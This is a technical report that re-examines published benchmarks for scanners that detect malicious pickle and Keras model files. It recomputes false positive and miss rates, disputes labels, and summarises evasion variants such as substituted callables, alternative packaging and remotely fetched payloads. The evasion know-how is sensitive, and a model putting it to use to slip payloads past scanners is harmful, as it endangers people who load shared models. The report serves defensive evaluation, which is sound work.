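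The table gives each scanner's FPR by source. As in the published results, it counts only the files that the scanner could read.

| Source of benign files | Files | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall corpus (own calculation) | 253 | 6.3% | about 38% | about 99% |
| No Hugging Face result | 685 | 0% | 22.8% | 99.4% |
| Labelled "unsafe" | 21 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
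| All of PickleBench | 959 | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% |

The 100% scores in the third row result almost entirely from how the group chose those files. A file qualified only if Hugging Face's scan had flagged it and the researchers then found it harmless, so all 21 are false positives of that scan by definition. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so running PickleScan on them again mostly repeats the scan that selected them. ModelScan is a separate program, but most of the 21 are fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr`, which is also on ModelScan's denylist.

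Including such files in a benchmark is reasonable because they show what a better scanner would need to get right, but averaging them with the rest skews the false positive rate. The 21 files are 0.2% of the recent pickle models that the group found but 2.2% of PickleBench's benign half, so they count about ten times too heavily. They also account for 21 of ModelScan's 37 false positives. Without them, ModelScan's FPR on PickleBench would be 2.2% instead of 4.9% (own calculations).

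The 685 files without a result have the opposite bias, because any file that Hugging Face had successfully scanned and flagged was ineligible. ModelScan raised no false alarms among the 476 it read, but how it would have classified the 209 it couldn't read is unknown. It isn't clear why Hugging Face had no result for the 685 files, since PickleScan read 98.4% of them when the researchers ran it themselves.

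PickleScan's published false positive count for the two new sets appears to be two too high. Qin and colleagues report 177 false positives among 697 "benign" files, but PickleScan read only 674 of the 685 files in one set and all 21 in the other, or 695 in total. The remaining two files appear to be the group's own attack files, which PickleScan also flagged. Excluding them leaves 175 false positives from these sets and raises the estimate for the PickleBall corpus from about 95 to about 97 (own calculations). That is close to, but not the same as, the 95 models that the weights-only unpickler blocked.

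### What the labels on recent popular files suggest

The 8,859 files with a Hugging Face result are closer to what a user would find on the hub than anything in the benchmark is. The scan flagged 0.24% of them if only "unsafe" counts as an alarm, and 34% if "caution" counts too (own calculations).

These are shares of files flagged, not false positive rates, because nobody checked the 8,838 files labelled "safe" or "caution". The difference is probably small. Even if 50 of the "caution" files were malicious, the higher figure would fall only from 34.1% to 33.7% (own calculation).

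As a rough guess, PickleBench's selection hardly matters for PickleScan, provided that an unknown import counts as an alarm. Adding the 674 files it read from the set without results to the 8,859 gives an overall rate of 33% (own calculation), not far from the published 28.7%. For ModelScan, the selection could matter a great deal. On the PickleBall corpus, it flagged the same 16 harmless files as PickleScan did when only dangerous imports counted, and it flagged all 21 of the "unsafe" ones. Nobody has published a test of whether ModelScan agrees with Hugging Face's "unsafe" label on the other recent files, but if it does, its FPR on them would be around 0.2% (own calculation), roughly a twentieth of its FPR on PickleBench.

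These percentages are shares of files, and the 9,544 recent pickle models come from only 929 repositories, an average of about ten each. A few projects that upload every stage of their training could therefore push the "caution" share up or down. Qin and colleagues don't give the labels by repository. Only one file in 400 was labeled "unsafe", but the most popular repository with such a file, from the BoltzGen protein-design project, had about 600,000 downloads a month, so even a rare label can worry many people.

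Someone from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked on Hugging Face's forum how to report an "unsafe" warning that they were "pretty sure" was wrong (*Unsafe classification and false-positive*). The warning was on CIRCL's model for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. Another user didn't know of a procedure and suggested Hugging Face's general documentation on pickle scanning.

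Milder warnings also create work for users who take them seriously. Kellas and colleagues describe a flair model for finding names in English text. It had over a million downloads, and Hugging Face marked its imports as suspicious. To confirm that it was harmless, they reviewed the file's operations and read flair's source code to check that the library needed them. Few users would do this for one model, let alone for a third of the pickle models they download.

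### Did SafePickle's authors choose files that scanners had flagged?

Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan on 648 benign files collected from Hugging Face, and it flagged every one. The same version, scored the same way, passed 92.55% of the benign files in the PickleBall corpus. It detected about 97% of the malicious files in each collection, so the benign files account for almost all of the difference between its F1 of 0.87 on PickleBall and 0.19 on Ohayon and colleagues' collection.

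An ordinary sample of harmless models is very unlikely to produce this result. If PickleScan flagged a third of such models, its chance of flagging ten unrelated ones in a row would be about 1 in 59,000 (own calculation), and here it flagged 648 in a row. The expected rate is also far below a third, because the group scored PickleScan by its "Infected files" count, which seems to exclude imports that are merely unknown.

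One explanation is that Ohayon and colleagues started from files that Hugging Face had already marked as unsafe, then sorted the harmless ones from the malicious ones. That would be a sensible way to look for malware, and it would give PickleScan an FPR near 100% for the same reason as in PickleBench's "unsafe" set. The paper is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. They labelled the files by converting the pickle instructions into readable Python code and looking for operations that a model doesn't need. They say the files cover computer vision, language processing and decision support, but not how they chose them.

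The other tools' results are of limited help in judging the selection. ModelScan appeared to flag every benign file, probably because of a fault in the group's test script. Fickling flagged about 14% of the benign files, compared with 43% in the PickleBall corpus, so the collection doesn't look suspicious by every tool's standards. However, Fickling's percentages seem to come from only part of each collection.

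PickleScan's 0% true negative rate could still be the result of a counting error that affected PickleScan only on this collection. The files are public, so anyone could check by looking up their Hugging Face labels. Until someone does, the rate is poor evidence of how PickleScan treats harmless models in general.

The same paper reports that about 98% of the "unsafe" flags on Hugging Face are wrong. That figure is a share of the flagged files, so it is not the false positive rate, which is a share of the harmless files. It corresponds to a precision of about 2%, which is compatible with only 0.24% of files being labeled "unsafe".

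### Tests by the scanners' makers

The developers of two scanners report almost no false positives, but their test files probably resemble the ones they used to build the scanners. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's machine-learning allowlist on clean files from public Hugging Face repositories and found that it passed 99% of them. With its shorter, strict default list, Fickling flagged about 99% of the benign files in PickleBench.

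The false positive rate for other files is still likely to be higher than 1%. The list works because most popular models use the same few imports, and Trail of Bits doesn't say whether its clean test files were separate from the 3,000 it used to compile the list. Even if they were separate, they came from the same hub, and a model from a small library or a company's private code could easily need an import that isn't on the list.

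ModelAudit's results conflict more sharply. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* describes several rounds of scanning real Hugging Face models and changing the program to remove false positives. The last round covered 100 models and produced none. Ali and Case later ran ModelAudit on the 252 benign models in the PickleBall corpus, and it flagged 91 of them, or 36%.

Chance can't explain the gap, because zero false alarms in 100 random models would rule out a true rate much above 3% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). But Promptfoo's last round was a regression run, which normally means retesting cases that the developers have already dealt with. If so, the result shows that the fixes worked but is weak evidence about models the developers had never seen. Changes between versions may also have contributed to the gap.

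The two tests may also define a false positive differently. Chhabria counts an alarm on GPTagalog, a language model for Tagalog, as a correct detection that several other scanners missed. Chhabria's reason is that the file refers to classes in the user's main program and calls a function that loads stored bytes, a pattern that also occurs in attacks. The article doesn't describe a harmful payload, and if the file has none, the alarm would count as a false positive in Ali and Case's test.

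### Why harmless models trigger alarms

Many false alarms on pickle files arise because scanners flag callables by name, regardless of how the file uses them. `getattr` is the best-documented case. A YOLO model, for example, may need a reference to the method that runs its detection layer. Python saves this reference as an instruction to fetch the layer's `forward` method, so loading the model calls `getattr`, which is harmless here.

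Qin and colleagues give four examples of benign models that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged.

| Model | Callable flagged | What the file uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 (object detection) | `getattr` | Fetching the detection layer's "forward" method |
| CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA | `getattr` | Looking up fixed training options, such as the type of learning schedule |
| AIFS (weather forecasting) | `functools.partial` | Preparing functions that create parts of the network |
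| BoltzGen (protein design) | `dim_zero_sum` from TorchMetrics | Restoring a tool that keeps a running average |

`functools.partial` takes a function and returns a version with some of its arguments already filled in. This is convenient when a network has many layers with the same settings, but the function could also be one that runs system commands. The name `partial` is the same in both cases, and the scanners' messages don't help the user tell the two uses apart, because ModelScan and PickleScan report a dangerous import without showing how the file uses it.

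Training software can widely spread callables that trigger scanner warnings. Ohayon and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves a file of training settings that uses `getattr`. People who upload that file with their model may get a warning even though they wrote no unusual code.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) warned that tools that look for particular libraries and function calls would produce both false positives and false negatives, because they don't analyse the code that actually runs. Their own system, MalHug, begins its check of dataset-loading scripts with a list that includes the functions `getattr` and `os.path.join`, the second of which only combines folder and file names. The list alone would flag a great many ordinary scripts, but MalHug uses it as a first filter before further analysis.

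Keras models have a similar problem with Lambda layers, which let a model's author include a small custom function in the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog both flagged harmless Lambda layers, though JFrog's passed harmless Keras models without them. JFrog labelled the flagged models "Unsafe", so their overall label on Hugging Face was also "Unsafe". If a scanner flags every Lambda layer and no other harmless Keras model, its FPR is the share of harmless models in the test set that have a Lambda layer, so an evaluator could get almost any FPR by choosing how many of these models to include.

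ModelAudit's 91 false alarms have other causes: misread weights and parameter names, and warnings about vulnerable software versions. Chhabria's sample output includes one of these version warnings, which labels a model "affected" by a flaw that is in older versions of PyTorch, not in the model, and advises the user to upgrade. Ali and Case don't say how many of the 91 came from each cause, so we can't work out what ModelAudit's FPR would be without the version warnings.

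Restricted loaders can fail on harmless models for reasons that have little to do with dangerous functions. Apart from the 44 YOLO models, PickleBall blocked seven benign models in the corpus. Four of them, one from flair and three from PyAnnote, contained extra information added after the model was created, so PickleBall's analysis of the library didn't cover it. Another PyAnnote model needed a callable that the library now keeps only for compatibility with old files. The last two, from MeloTTS, loaded correctly, but using them opened a second pickle file that called something outside the allowlist.

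Chhabria explains that saving the same scikit-learn model with a different tool, or after upgrading Python or a library, can change the instructions in the file. A scanner whose allowlist works with Python 3.10 might then flag clean models made with Python 3.13. A scanner's FPR can therefore rise over time even if the scanner and the kinds of model people make stay the same.

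## Malicious files: who decides the label, and what counts as harm

A false negative rate depends on the malicious files in the test set, just as a false positive rate depends on the benign ones. The false negative rate is also harder to measure, because people disagree about which files are malicious. For example, ModelShield missed 37 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall corpus, but 16 of them only print text and one has no payload.

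### How files get their labels

The most direct method is to list a file's pickle instructions and read them. The reader sees which callables the file uses and with what arguments, then judges whether a model would need them. This is slow. In PickleBench, Qin and colleagues recorded an average of 2,995 loading steps per model and a maximum of 15,484. In one malicious file, only two of 258 steps mattered, and a reader could easily miss them. Some payloads also aren't in the instructions, because the file fetches them while loading.

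Ohayon and colleagues made the files easier to read by converting them into ordinary Python code. Their tool, Pickle2py, finds the pickle data with code borrowed from PickleScan, then uses Fickling to reconstruct the program without running the file. The person labelling the file can't see anything that PickleScan's code fails to find or that Fickling fails to parse. The group then tested PickleScan and Fickling on files labelled this way. If files that defeat either tool dropped out or got the wrong label, the test would make both tools look more accurate than they are.

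A third method is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what it does. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes running 12,973 models this way. The tracer flagged 86. One researcher examined the traces, a more experienced one reviewed the results, and they classified 14 of the models as malicious. The other 72 had only opened and closed a connection to the machine they were running on.

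A sandbox shows what happened in one run, but a payload may run only on a certain input or date, need a package that isn't installed, or work only on another operating system. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes a model that downloads its harmful code from a public text-sharing site. If someone had deleted that page before the test, the run would have shown little more than a failed download.

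Researchers often check only the files that their own tool has flagged. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that a new tool flagged 23 of 77,974 Hugging Face models and that manual inspection found all 23 to be malicious. This is good evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but its false negative rate is unknown because nobody inspected the other 77,951 models.

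Researchers usually use popularity as a shortcut for identifying benign files. Kellas and colleagues required at least 100 downloads a month and added other checks, while Nambiar and colleagues ranked models by "likes". Ohayon and colleagues call the assumption that popular models are benign "fragile", and point out that attackers can take over a trusted repository or upload files with a vendor's leaked access key.

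A threshold of 100 downloads is too low to be reassuring on its own. Ali and Case found a model that gave an outsider control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. Another had 126 within an hour of its upload. Some of these downloads may have come from automated systems, but that's true of harmless models too. A million downloads over several years is much better evidence, since more people have had a chance to notice a problem.

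The last method is to copy the labels from an earlier paper, as several groups have done with the PickleBall corpus. This saves a lot of work and makes results easier to compare, but it also copies any mistakes in the labels.

### A malicious label on a harmless RoBERTa model

At least one mistake spread this way. The PickleBall corpus labels the RoBERTa classifier as malicious, but Qin and colleagues found no payload in it, and Ali and Case independently found none either.

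Qin and colleagues then counted the file as benign, while Ali and Case kept it among the 84 malicious files because removing it would not change the ranking of the tools.

They are right about the ranking, but one file can noticeably change a low error rate. ModelAudit missed two of the 84 files, including this one, so correcting the label halves its FNR from 2.4% to 1.2%. ModelScan's falls from 10.7% to 9.6% (own calculations). The correction also counts slightly against PickleBall, the restricted loader, because one of its 84 apparent successes was a false positive. It blocked the RoBERTa model only because none of its allowlists covers the library used to make that model.

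Keeping the old label makes the new scores comparable with those that Kellas and colleagues published. It is probably best to report both versions, which adds one line to a table.

### ModelShield's 37 misses

Ali and Case examined every malicious file that ModelShield missed, which few evaluations do. Their results show how much the missed files counted in a single FNR can vary.

| Reason for the miss | Files | What happened |
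|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1 | The RoBERTa model has no payload |
| Missing packages | 5 | ModelShield detected all five once the packages were installed |
| Windows payload | 4 | The test machines ran Linux |
| Broken payload | 4 | Two contain programming errors, and two need a file that isn't in the model |
| Prints text | 16 | The payload runs and displays a message |
| Writes a harmless file | 4 | One creates a file called "YOUAREHACKED.txt" |
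| Other harmless behaviour | 3 | One compiles code without running it, one opens a debugger, and one rebuilds an array of numbers |

The file that rebuilds an array may be a second mislabelled file. Ali and Case describe its imports as benign, but they list it under harmless behaviour, not as mislabelled. It uses a NumPy loading function, and Kellas and colleagues say three of the malicious models use functions of this kind to load a further payload. If this file is one of those three, the teams disagree about what it contains.

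According to Ali and Case, none of the 37 misses is a classification error, because ModelShield never observed a malicious pattern and then failed to flag it. This distinction is useful for improving ModelShield, but the payload could still run after a clean scan on a computer that uses Windows or has the missing packages installed.

The next table shows ModelShield's recall under different definitions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all rows except the first are this report's own calculations.

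| What counts as a malicious file | Detected | Recall | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file with a malicious label, as reported | 47 of 84 | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| The same files, with the missing packages installed | 52 of 84 | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Leaving out the mislabelled file and the 23 harmless payloads | 52 of 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Also leaving out the four broken payloads | 52 of 56 | 92.9% | 7.1% |

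The biggest change comes from the third row, even though the scanner and all the scan results are the same. One could go further and say that a Linux tool shouldn't have to detect Windows payloads. That would exclude the last four misses and give a recall of 100%.

The higher figures may be overstated. Ali and Case explained the misses in detail but did not publish the same breakdown for the 47 files that ModelShield caught, some of which may also be harmless. The corpus drew on the 2024 study's 14 malicious models, which include one that lists the files in a folder and another that displays "pwnd!". Both start another program to do so, which ModelShield normally treats as an attack. If these two are among its 47 detections, a consistent definition of harm would make them false positives. The recall of 86.7% would then be slightly too high, and the FPR would no longer be zero.

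The definition can also change which scanner scores better. On the original labels, ModelScan has an F1 of 0.86 and ModelShield has 0.72. If the RoBERTa model and the 23 harmless payloads count as benign, ModelScan's F1 falls to between 0.69 and 0.79, while ModelShield's rises to 0.88, even without installing the missing packages (own calculations). ModelScan's score falls because it must have flagged at least 15 of these 24 files. It flagged 75 of the original 84, and only 60 of the 84 would still count as malicious. The 0.88 assumes that all of ModelShield's detections are harmful, but ModelShield would still score higher with two or three exceptions.

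### Is a printed message an attack?

Most of the disputed files contain a proof-of-concept payload, meaning code that someone put in a model to show that the code can run. The groups that built the test sets define "malicious" differently, so they disagree on how to label these files.

Kellas and colleagues count as malicious any manipulation of a pickle file that makes it run arbitrary code. Qin and colleagues tell their scanner's language model that a benign file should only load a model's structure and weights, and that anything else is malicious. Ali and Case require an observable harmful action. Nambiar and colleagues look for unsafe behaviour beyond what models normally do, so it's unclear whether the printed message counts, since it isn't normal but isn't obviously unsafe.

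Each definition suits the tool that its authors built: PickleBall blocks any unnecessary call, while ModelShield can react only to harm that it observes.

The case for the strict definition is that a payload that prints a message and one that steals a password can use the same callable with different arguments. The printing file is therefore a fair test for a static scanner that looks at callables, because a scanner that misses it would probably also miss the one that steals a password. A payload that looks harmless in one run may also behave differently on another machine, and the repository's owner can later replace it with a harmful one.

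The strict definition suits people who have to decide whether to load a file, especially on a computer that holds passwords or customer data. They lose little by rejecting a model that contains an unexplained print command. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unexplained, because with a small or private library it may take an expert to say which calls belong in a model.

The case for counting only harmful behaviour is that people who investigate attacks need to distinguish a security researcher's demonstration from a crime. Ali and Case report 41 malicious models from a scan of Hugging Face. At least 31 of these are in repositories with "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names (own count). The paper describes only two as real-world malware. Someone deciding what to block could reasonably use 41, but two is more useful for estimating the number of active attackers.

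Intent is hard to infer from a file. The 2024 study found three models that open a web browser and print a message. Two of them contain a comment about being "extra sneaky", followed by code that removes traces of what they did. The researchers concluded that the uploaders were probably testing an attack and perhaps ways to hide it. Someone could run such a test for research or to prepare for a crime.

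Harm is also hard to define consistently. Ali and Case count writing a file called "p0wn3d.txt" as harmless. But when a language model flagged a file that runs `touch`, a command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date, they confirmed it as malicious and added a matching pattern to ModelShield. The distinction is probably that `touch` is a separate program, and there is no good reason for a model to start one. That rule is sensible for detecting attacks, but it classifies files by how they act rather than by how much damage they do. In another test, ModelShield passed a model that read a sensitive file and did nothing further with it, though many users would want to know about that.

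Language models have to make the same choice, and one of those that Qin and colleagues tried excused 24 proof-of-concept files.

A test set could avoid much of this dispute by labelling each file benign, proof of concept or harmful. Evaluators could then report how many files of each kind a scanner flags, and readers could decide whether the proofs of concept matter to them. The strict definition seems the better default for static scanners, because the harmlessness of a particular message is weak evidence of what the scanner can detect. Evaluators of dynamic scanners need to report both figures.

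### What zero misses can show

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler and PickleBall missed none of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall corpus, and DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, missed none of the 92 in PickleBench. These are good results, but both samples are small.

If a scanner misses a share p of all attacks, and the test files are independent random examples of those attacks, its chance of catching all n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. That rate is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

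| Files tested without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5.0% |
| 84 | 3.6% |
| 92 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is the number of files left in the PickleBall corpus after removing the RoBERTa model and the 23 harmless payloads. A narrower definition of "malicious" thus gives a cleaner test set but a less certain result. DITTO repeated its test three times, which shows how stable its answers are, but the sample is still 92 files, not 276.

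The same rule applies to checks for missed malware. The 2024 study examined a random sample of 383 models, found nothing malicious and concluded that its tracer, ModelTracer, hadn't missed anything. But zero in 383 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8%, or about 100 malicious models among the 12,887 that ModelTracer hadn't flagged (own calculation), seven times as many as the 14 it found. The true number may well be zero, but the sample was too small to show it. ModelTracer later missed nearly half of the malicious files in the PickleBall corpus.

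The uncertainty is larger than the rule gives, because the files aren't independent. Nine of the 14 malicious models in the 2024 study contain the same payload code and differ only in the address they connect to. A scanner that catches one will probably catch all nine. If the 84 files in the PickleBall corpus contained only 40 different attacks, for example, the highest plausible miss rate would be 7.5% instead of 3.6% (own calculation). Newer collections have the same problem. One account uploaded nine of the 41 models that Ali and Case found, and four accounts uploaded 22 of them (own count).

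The test sets also overlap with each other.

| Malicious set | Files | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall corpus | 84 | 82 from two earlier projects, 2 made by Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBench | 92 | 83 from the PickleBall corpus, 9 made to evade scanners |
| Ohayon and colleagues' copy of the corpus | 82 | The PickleBall corpus |
| Ohayon and colleagues' own collection | 79 | Hugging Face; overlap with the corpus unknown |

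Nambiar and colleagues use malicious files from the MalHug survey, one of the two projects that supplied the PickleBall corpus. The four groups that tested scanners on the corpus or on PickleBench used malicious sets totaling 342 files, but only about 93 of these are distinct (own calculation). Because the files overlap so much, a second group that gets the same score for a scanner confirms that the first group ran it correctly, but adds almost no evidence about how the scanner would handle other attacks.

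The rule of three applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and most of the files in these sets are there because an earlier tool found them. A much larger collection from the same sources would have the same limitation. An attacker who can test a payload against the public scanners before uploading it will choose one they miss. The nine evasive files in PickleBench are a small attempt to represent such payloads.

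## Tests with purpose-built malicious files

Researchers who want malicious files that no earlier tool selected usually have to make them. They then know what each file does, can check that the payload works, and can change one thing at a time. But they also choose which attacks to include, and a scanner's score depends heavily on that choice.

### Payloads injected into clean models

The simplest method is to add a payload to a clean model. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's machine-learning allowlist this way in September 2025, using clean pickles from public Hugging Face repositories and copies of such files with payloads injected. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits doesn't describe the payloads or give the number of files, so we can't work out a margin of error for either figure.

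Fickling's 100% detection rate is not very surprising, because the tool should catch any payload that imports at least one callable outside its reviewed allowlist. A miss would have meant a mistake in that review or a bug in the program. The test is useful for finding such errors, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Some detections in an injected set may also have nothing to do with the payload. If a scanner already flags a clean model, it will probably still flag the model after someone adds a payload. Suppose it flags a share f of the clean models and detects a share d of the payloads in the others. Then:

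recall = f + (1 − f) × d

Fickling's strict default list flagged about 99% of the benign models in PickleBench, so its recall on injected copies of those models would be about 99% even if Fickling detected none of the payloads (own calculation). This problem hardly matters for Fickling's machine-learning list, which flags only about 1% of benign models. A fairer test would inject payloads only into clean models that the scanner passes, then count how many it flags.

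INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a later bug that disabled the allowlist check in Fickling versions up to 0.1.11. One check marked every import as already reported, so the allowlist check, which ran next, skipped them all. Fickling's other checks could still flag well-known dangerous functions, so it might have scored perfectly on a test set made only of obvious payloads.

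Trail of Bits' result may still be right. The bug may not have existed at the time, or the test may have used Fickling's restricted loader, which Trail of Bits' *fickling 0.1.11* (2026) describes as a separate mode.

Injected sets can also look much larger than they are. If a tester adds each of four payloads to 1,000 clean models, the result is 4,000 malicious files but only four attacks. A scanner that detects all four could still have a miss rate of up to 53% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). Using 1,000 models tests whether the scanner can find those payloads in different surroundings, but it gives very weak evidence about a fifth payload, especially if the tester took the first four from published examples that the scanner's maker has also read.

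In *Detecting AI Pickling*, published by the security training institute SANS, Nice (2026) examined whether a company could use a static scan to decide which outside models to admit to its internal collection. Nice varied the file format by saving clean and poisoned models in three common ways, and varied the injected code by using several families of high-risk pickle instructions. The study tested four tools, which were Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and a plain pickletools listing of the instructions.

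The tools could detect injected code, but some flagged too many clean models, and others missed poisoned models in certain formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail policy based on a single tool is brittle.

It is important to report results separately for each format, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. In a test with equal numbers of malicious files in three formats, a scanner with a recall of 67% might miss a third of the files in each format, or it might catch every file in two formats and none in the third. In the second case, a company that uses only the third format would get no protection.

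### Eleven files chosen by a scanner's maker

Promptfoo sells security tools and makes ModelAudit. In June 2025, the company's chief executive, Webster, compared ModelAudit with ModelScan on 11 files in *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*.

| Measure | ModelAudit 0.1.0 | ModelScan 0.8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Files with at least one reported issue | 8 | 3 |
| Issues reported | 16 | 3 |

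The comparison of 16 issues with 3 partly measures how many issues each program reports for the same attack. For a pickle that runs a system command, ModelScan reported the dangerous function. ModelAudit reported the function and the REDUCE instruction that calls it as separate issues, although harmless models also contain REDUCE.

Counting files instead gives 8 to 3, but much of that gap comes from the choice of files. Of the 11 files, only five were pickles, three were configuration files, two were archives, and one was in PMML, a text format for describing models. ModelScan doesn't read configuration files or PMML, so it couldn't find anything in four of the 11. One configuration file contained exposed access keys, which are a security problem but aren't code that runs when someone loads a model.

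The programs differed less on pickle files, where ModelAudit read all five and ModelScan read four. ModelScan found nothing in the archives, so all three of its alarms must have been on pickles (own inference). Four of the pickles were malicious, so it missed at least one.

Only one of the 11 files was a harmless model, so the false positive rate had to be either 0% or 100%. ModelAudit later raised far more false alarms than ModelScan on the PickleBall corpus, a difference this test was too small to reveal.

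Promptfoo published its test files and scripts, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The result is reasonable evidence that ModelAudit reads more formats, but poor evidence about which program classifies models more accurately.

### Matched pairs

An injected model is harmful, and it also contains something unusual that the clean original lacks. A scanner that flags anything unusual will therefore do well at telling the two apart. A harder test uses matched pairs, in which a harmless file and a harmful file share the same suspicious feature.

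| What the scanner flags | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful file | It can tell the two apart |
| Both files | It reacts to the feature itself |
| Neither file | It doesn't detect the feature or the harm |
| Only the harmless file | It has the pair backwards |

If a test consists entirely of such pairs, recall minus the false positive rate equals the share of pairs in the first row minus the share in the last. A scanner that flags every file has a recall of 100%, but the difference is zero. It is also zero for a scanner that flags nothing.

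*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* includes two pairs of Keras model files with Lambda layers, which hold small custom functions. The harmless layer did nothing, and the malicious one opened a command shell. The researchers saved each model in an older and a newer Keras format and uploaded all four files to Hugging Face, along with two models that had no Lambda layer.

| Model | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's overall label |
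|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless layer, older format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious layer, older format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless layer, newer format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious layer, newer format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Neither JFrog's scanner nor Protect AI's could tell the harmless Lambda layers from the malicious ones. JFrog's flagged all four files with a Lambda layer. Protect AI's flagged the harmless file in the newer pair but not the malicious one, and it returned nothing for the malicious file in the older pair. PickleScan and ClamAV flagged none of the six files.

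Hugging Face's overall label flagged both malicious models and passed both models without a Lambda layer, so it would have made no errors in a test without the two harmless Lambda models. Including them raises the false positive rate from 0% to 50%, and using only the matched pairs would raise it to 100% (own calculations).

Protect AI warned that a Lambda layer can run code during loading, which is a fair description of the risk, but JFrog wrongly warned that the harmless model's layers contained malicious code.

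Two pairs are a tiny sample, and both involve the same feature. They should have been easy, though, because a program that examined the code inside the layer could have distinguished a function that does nothing from one that opens a shell.

The researchers uploaded a working exploit for each of six security flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. One was the malicious model in the older Keras format. Protect AI marked another of the Keras exploits "suspicious", but it gave the harmless Lambda models the same warning, so it had reacted to the Lambda layer and probably hadn't detected the exploit.

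Hugging Face's overall label was "Unsafe" for three of the six exploits and "Safe" for the two Skops files described in the introduction. The sixth never got a label because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue. The false negative rate is 40% if we leave that file out and 50% if we count it as passed (own calculations).

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a more secure way to share models than pickle. None of the hub's scanners supported the format, so a harmless Skops file would presumably also have been labelled "Safe", although the team didn't test one. If so, users couldn't tell from the label whether a Skops file was dangerous. Skops 0.12.0 fixed the two flaws, so these files threaten only people with older versions.

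Users may still find the label reassuring. The team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub like Hugging Face, which runs security scanners.

### Alarms that harmless TensorFlow models also trigger

Ali and Case made a similar check when they tested ModelShield and four static scanners on four TensorFlow attacks, which misuse operations that legitimate models also need. ModelAudit flagged all four attacks and ModelScan flagged two, but both gave the same warnings about harmless models with the same operations, so Ali and Case didn't count these detections. The other two static scanners, PickleScan and Fickling, don't support the format.

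The rule lowers ModelAudit's score from four out of four to zero. That is fair as a measure of whether the scanner can recognise an attack. But a user who rejects every flagged model would still be protected, though they would also lose some harmless models. Publishing the alarms on both malicious and harmless models would let readers judge that trade-off.

Ali and Case don't describe applying the TensorFlow rule to the 25 pickle-based attacks in the same test, where it could also have changed the scores. In their run on the PickleBall corpus, the same version of Fickling flagged all 252 harmless models. If it also flags harmless versions of the 25 attack files, some of its detections should not count under the rule. Ali and Case report no results for such versions.

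### A retest of known evasion techniques

The 25 pickle-based files come from published work on evading scanners. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found 133 functions that attackers could exploit, and even the best scanner they tested missed 89% of them. Ali and Case made 15 of the files to test whether scanners recognise different functions, and 10 to test whether they can find a payload when the model is packaged differently. All 25 carry a payload that reads a private login key.

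| Kind of variant | Number | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted functions | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Packaging | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| TensorFlow attacks | 4 | 0 | Not supported | Not supported | 0 | 4 |
| Total (own calculation) | 29 | 9 (31%) | 14 (48%) | 18 (62%) | 19 (66%) | 29 (100%) |

The first row measures how well a scanner judges unfamiliar functions, and the second measures whether it can find the pickle instructions at all. Fickling did best of the static scanners on the first test but caught only three of ten on the second.

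The totals also depend on how varied the test files are. Five of the 15 "substituted" functions are well-known dangerous ones that all four static scanners caught. They help check that the scanners work, but using them hardly counts as evasion. Five of the packaging variants are near copies of each other, and all four static scanners missed all five. This report's own adjustments, shown in the next table, remove the five well-known functions and count the near copies as a single variant.

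| Counting rule | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, as published | 7 of 15 (47%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Functions, without the well-known ones | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Packaging, as published | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Packaging, near copies counted once | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

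ModelScan's score for functions falls by more than half, while ModelAudit's score for packaging rises from 50% to 83%. Neither way of counting is the only correct one, because counting five near copies five times would be reasonable if attackers used all of them equally often.

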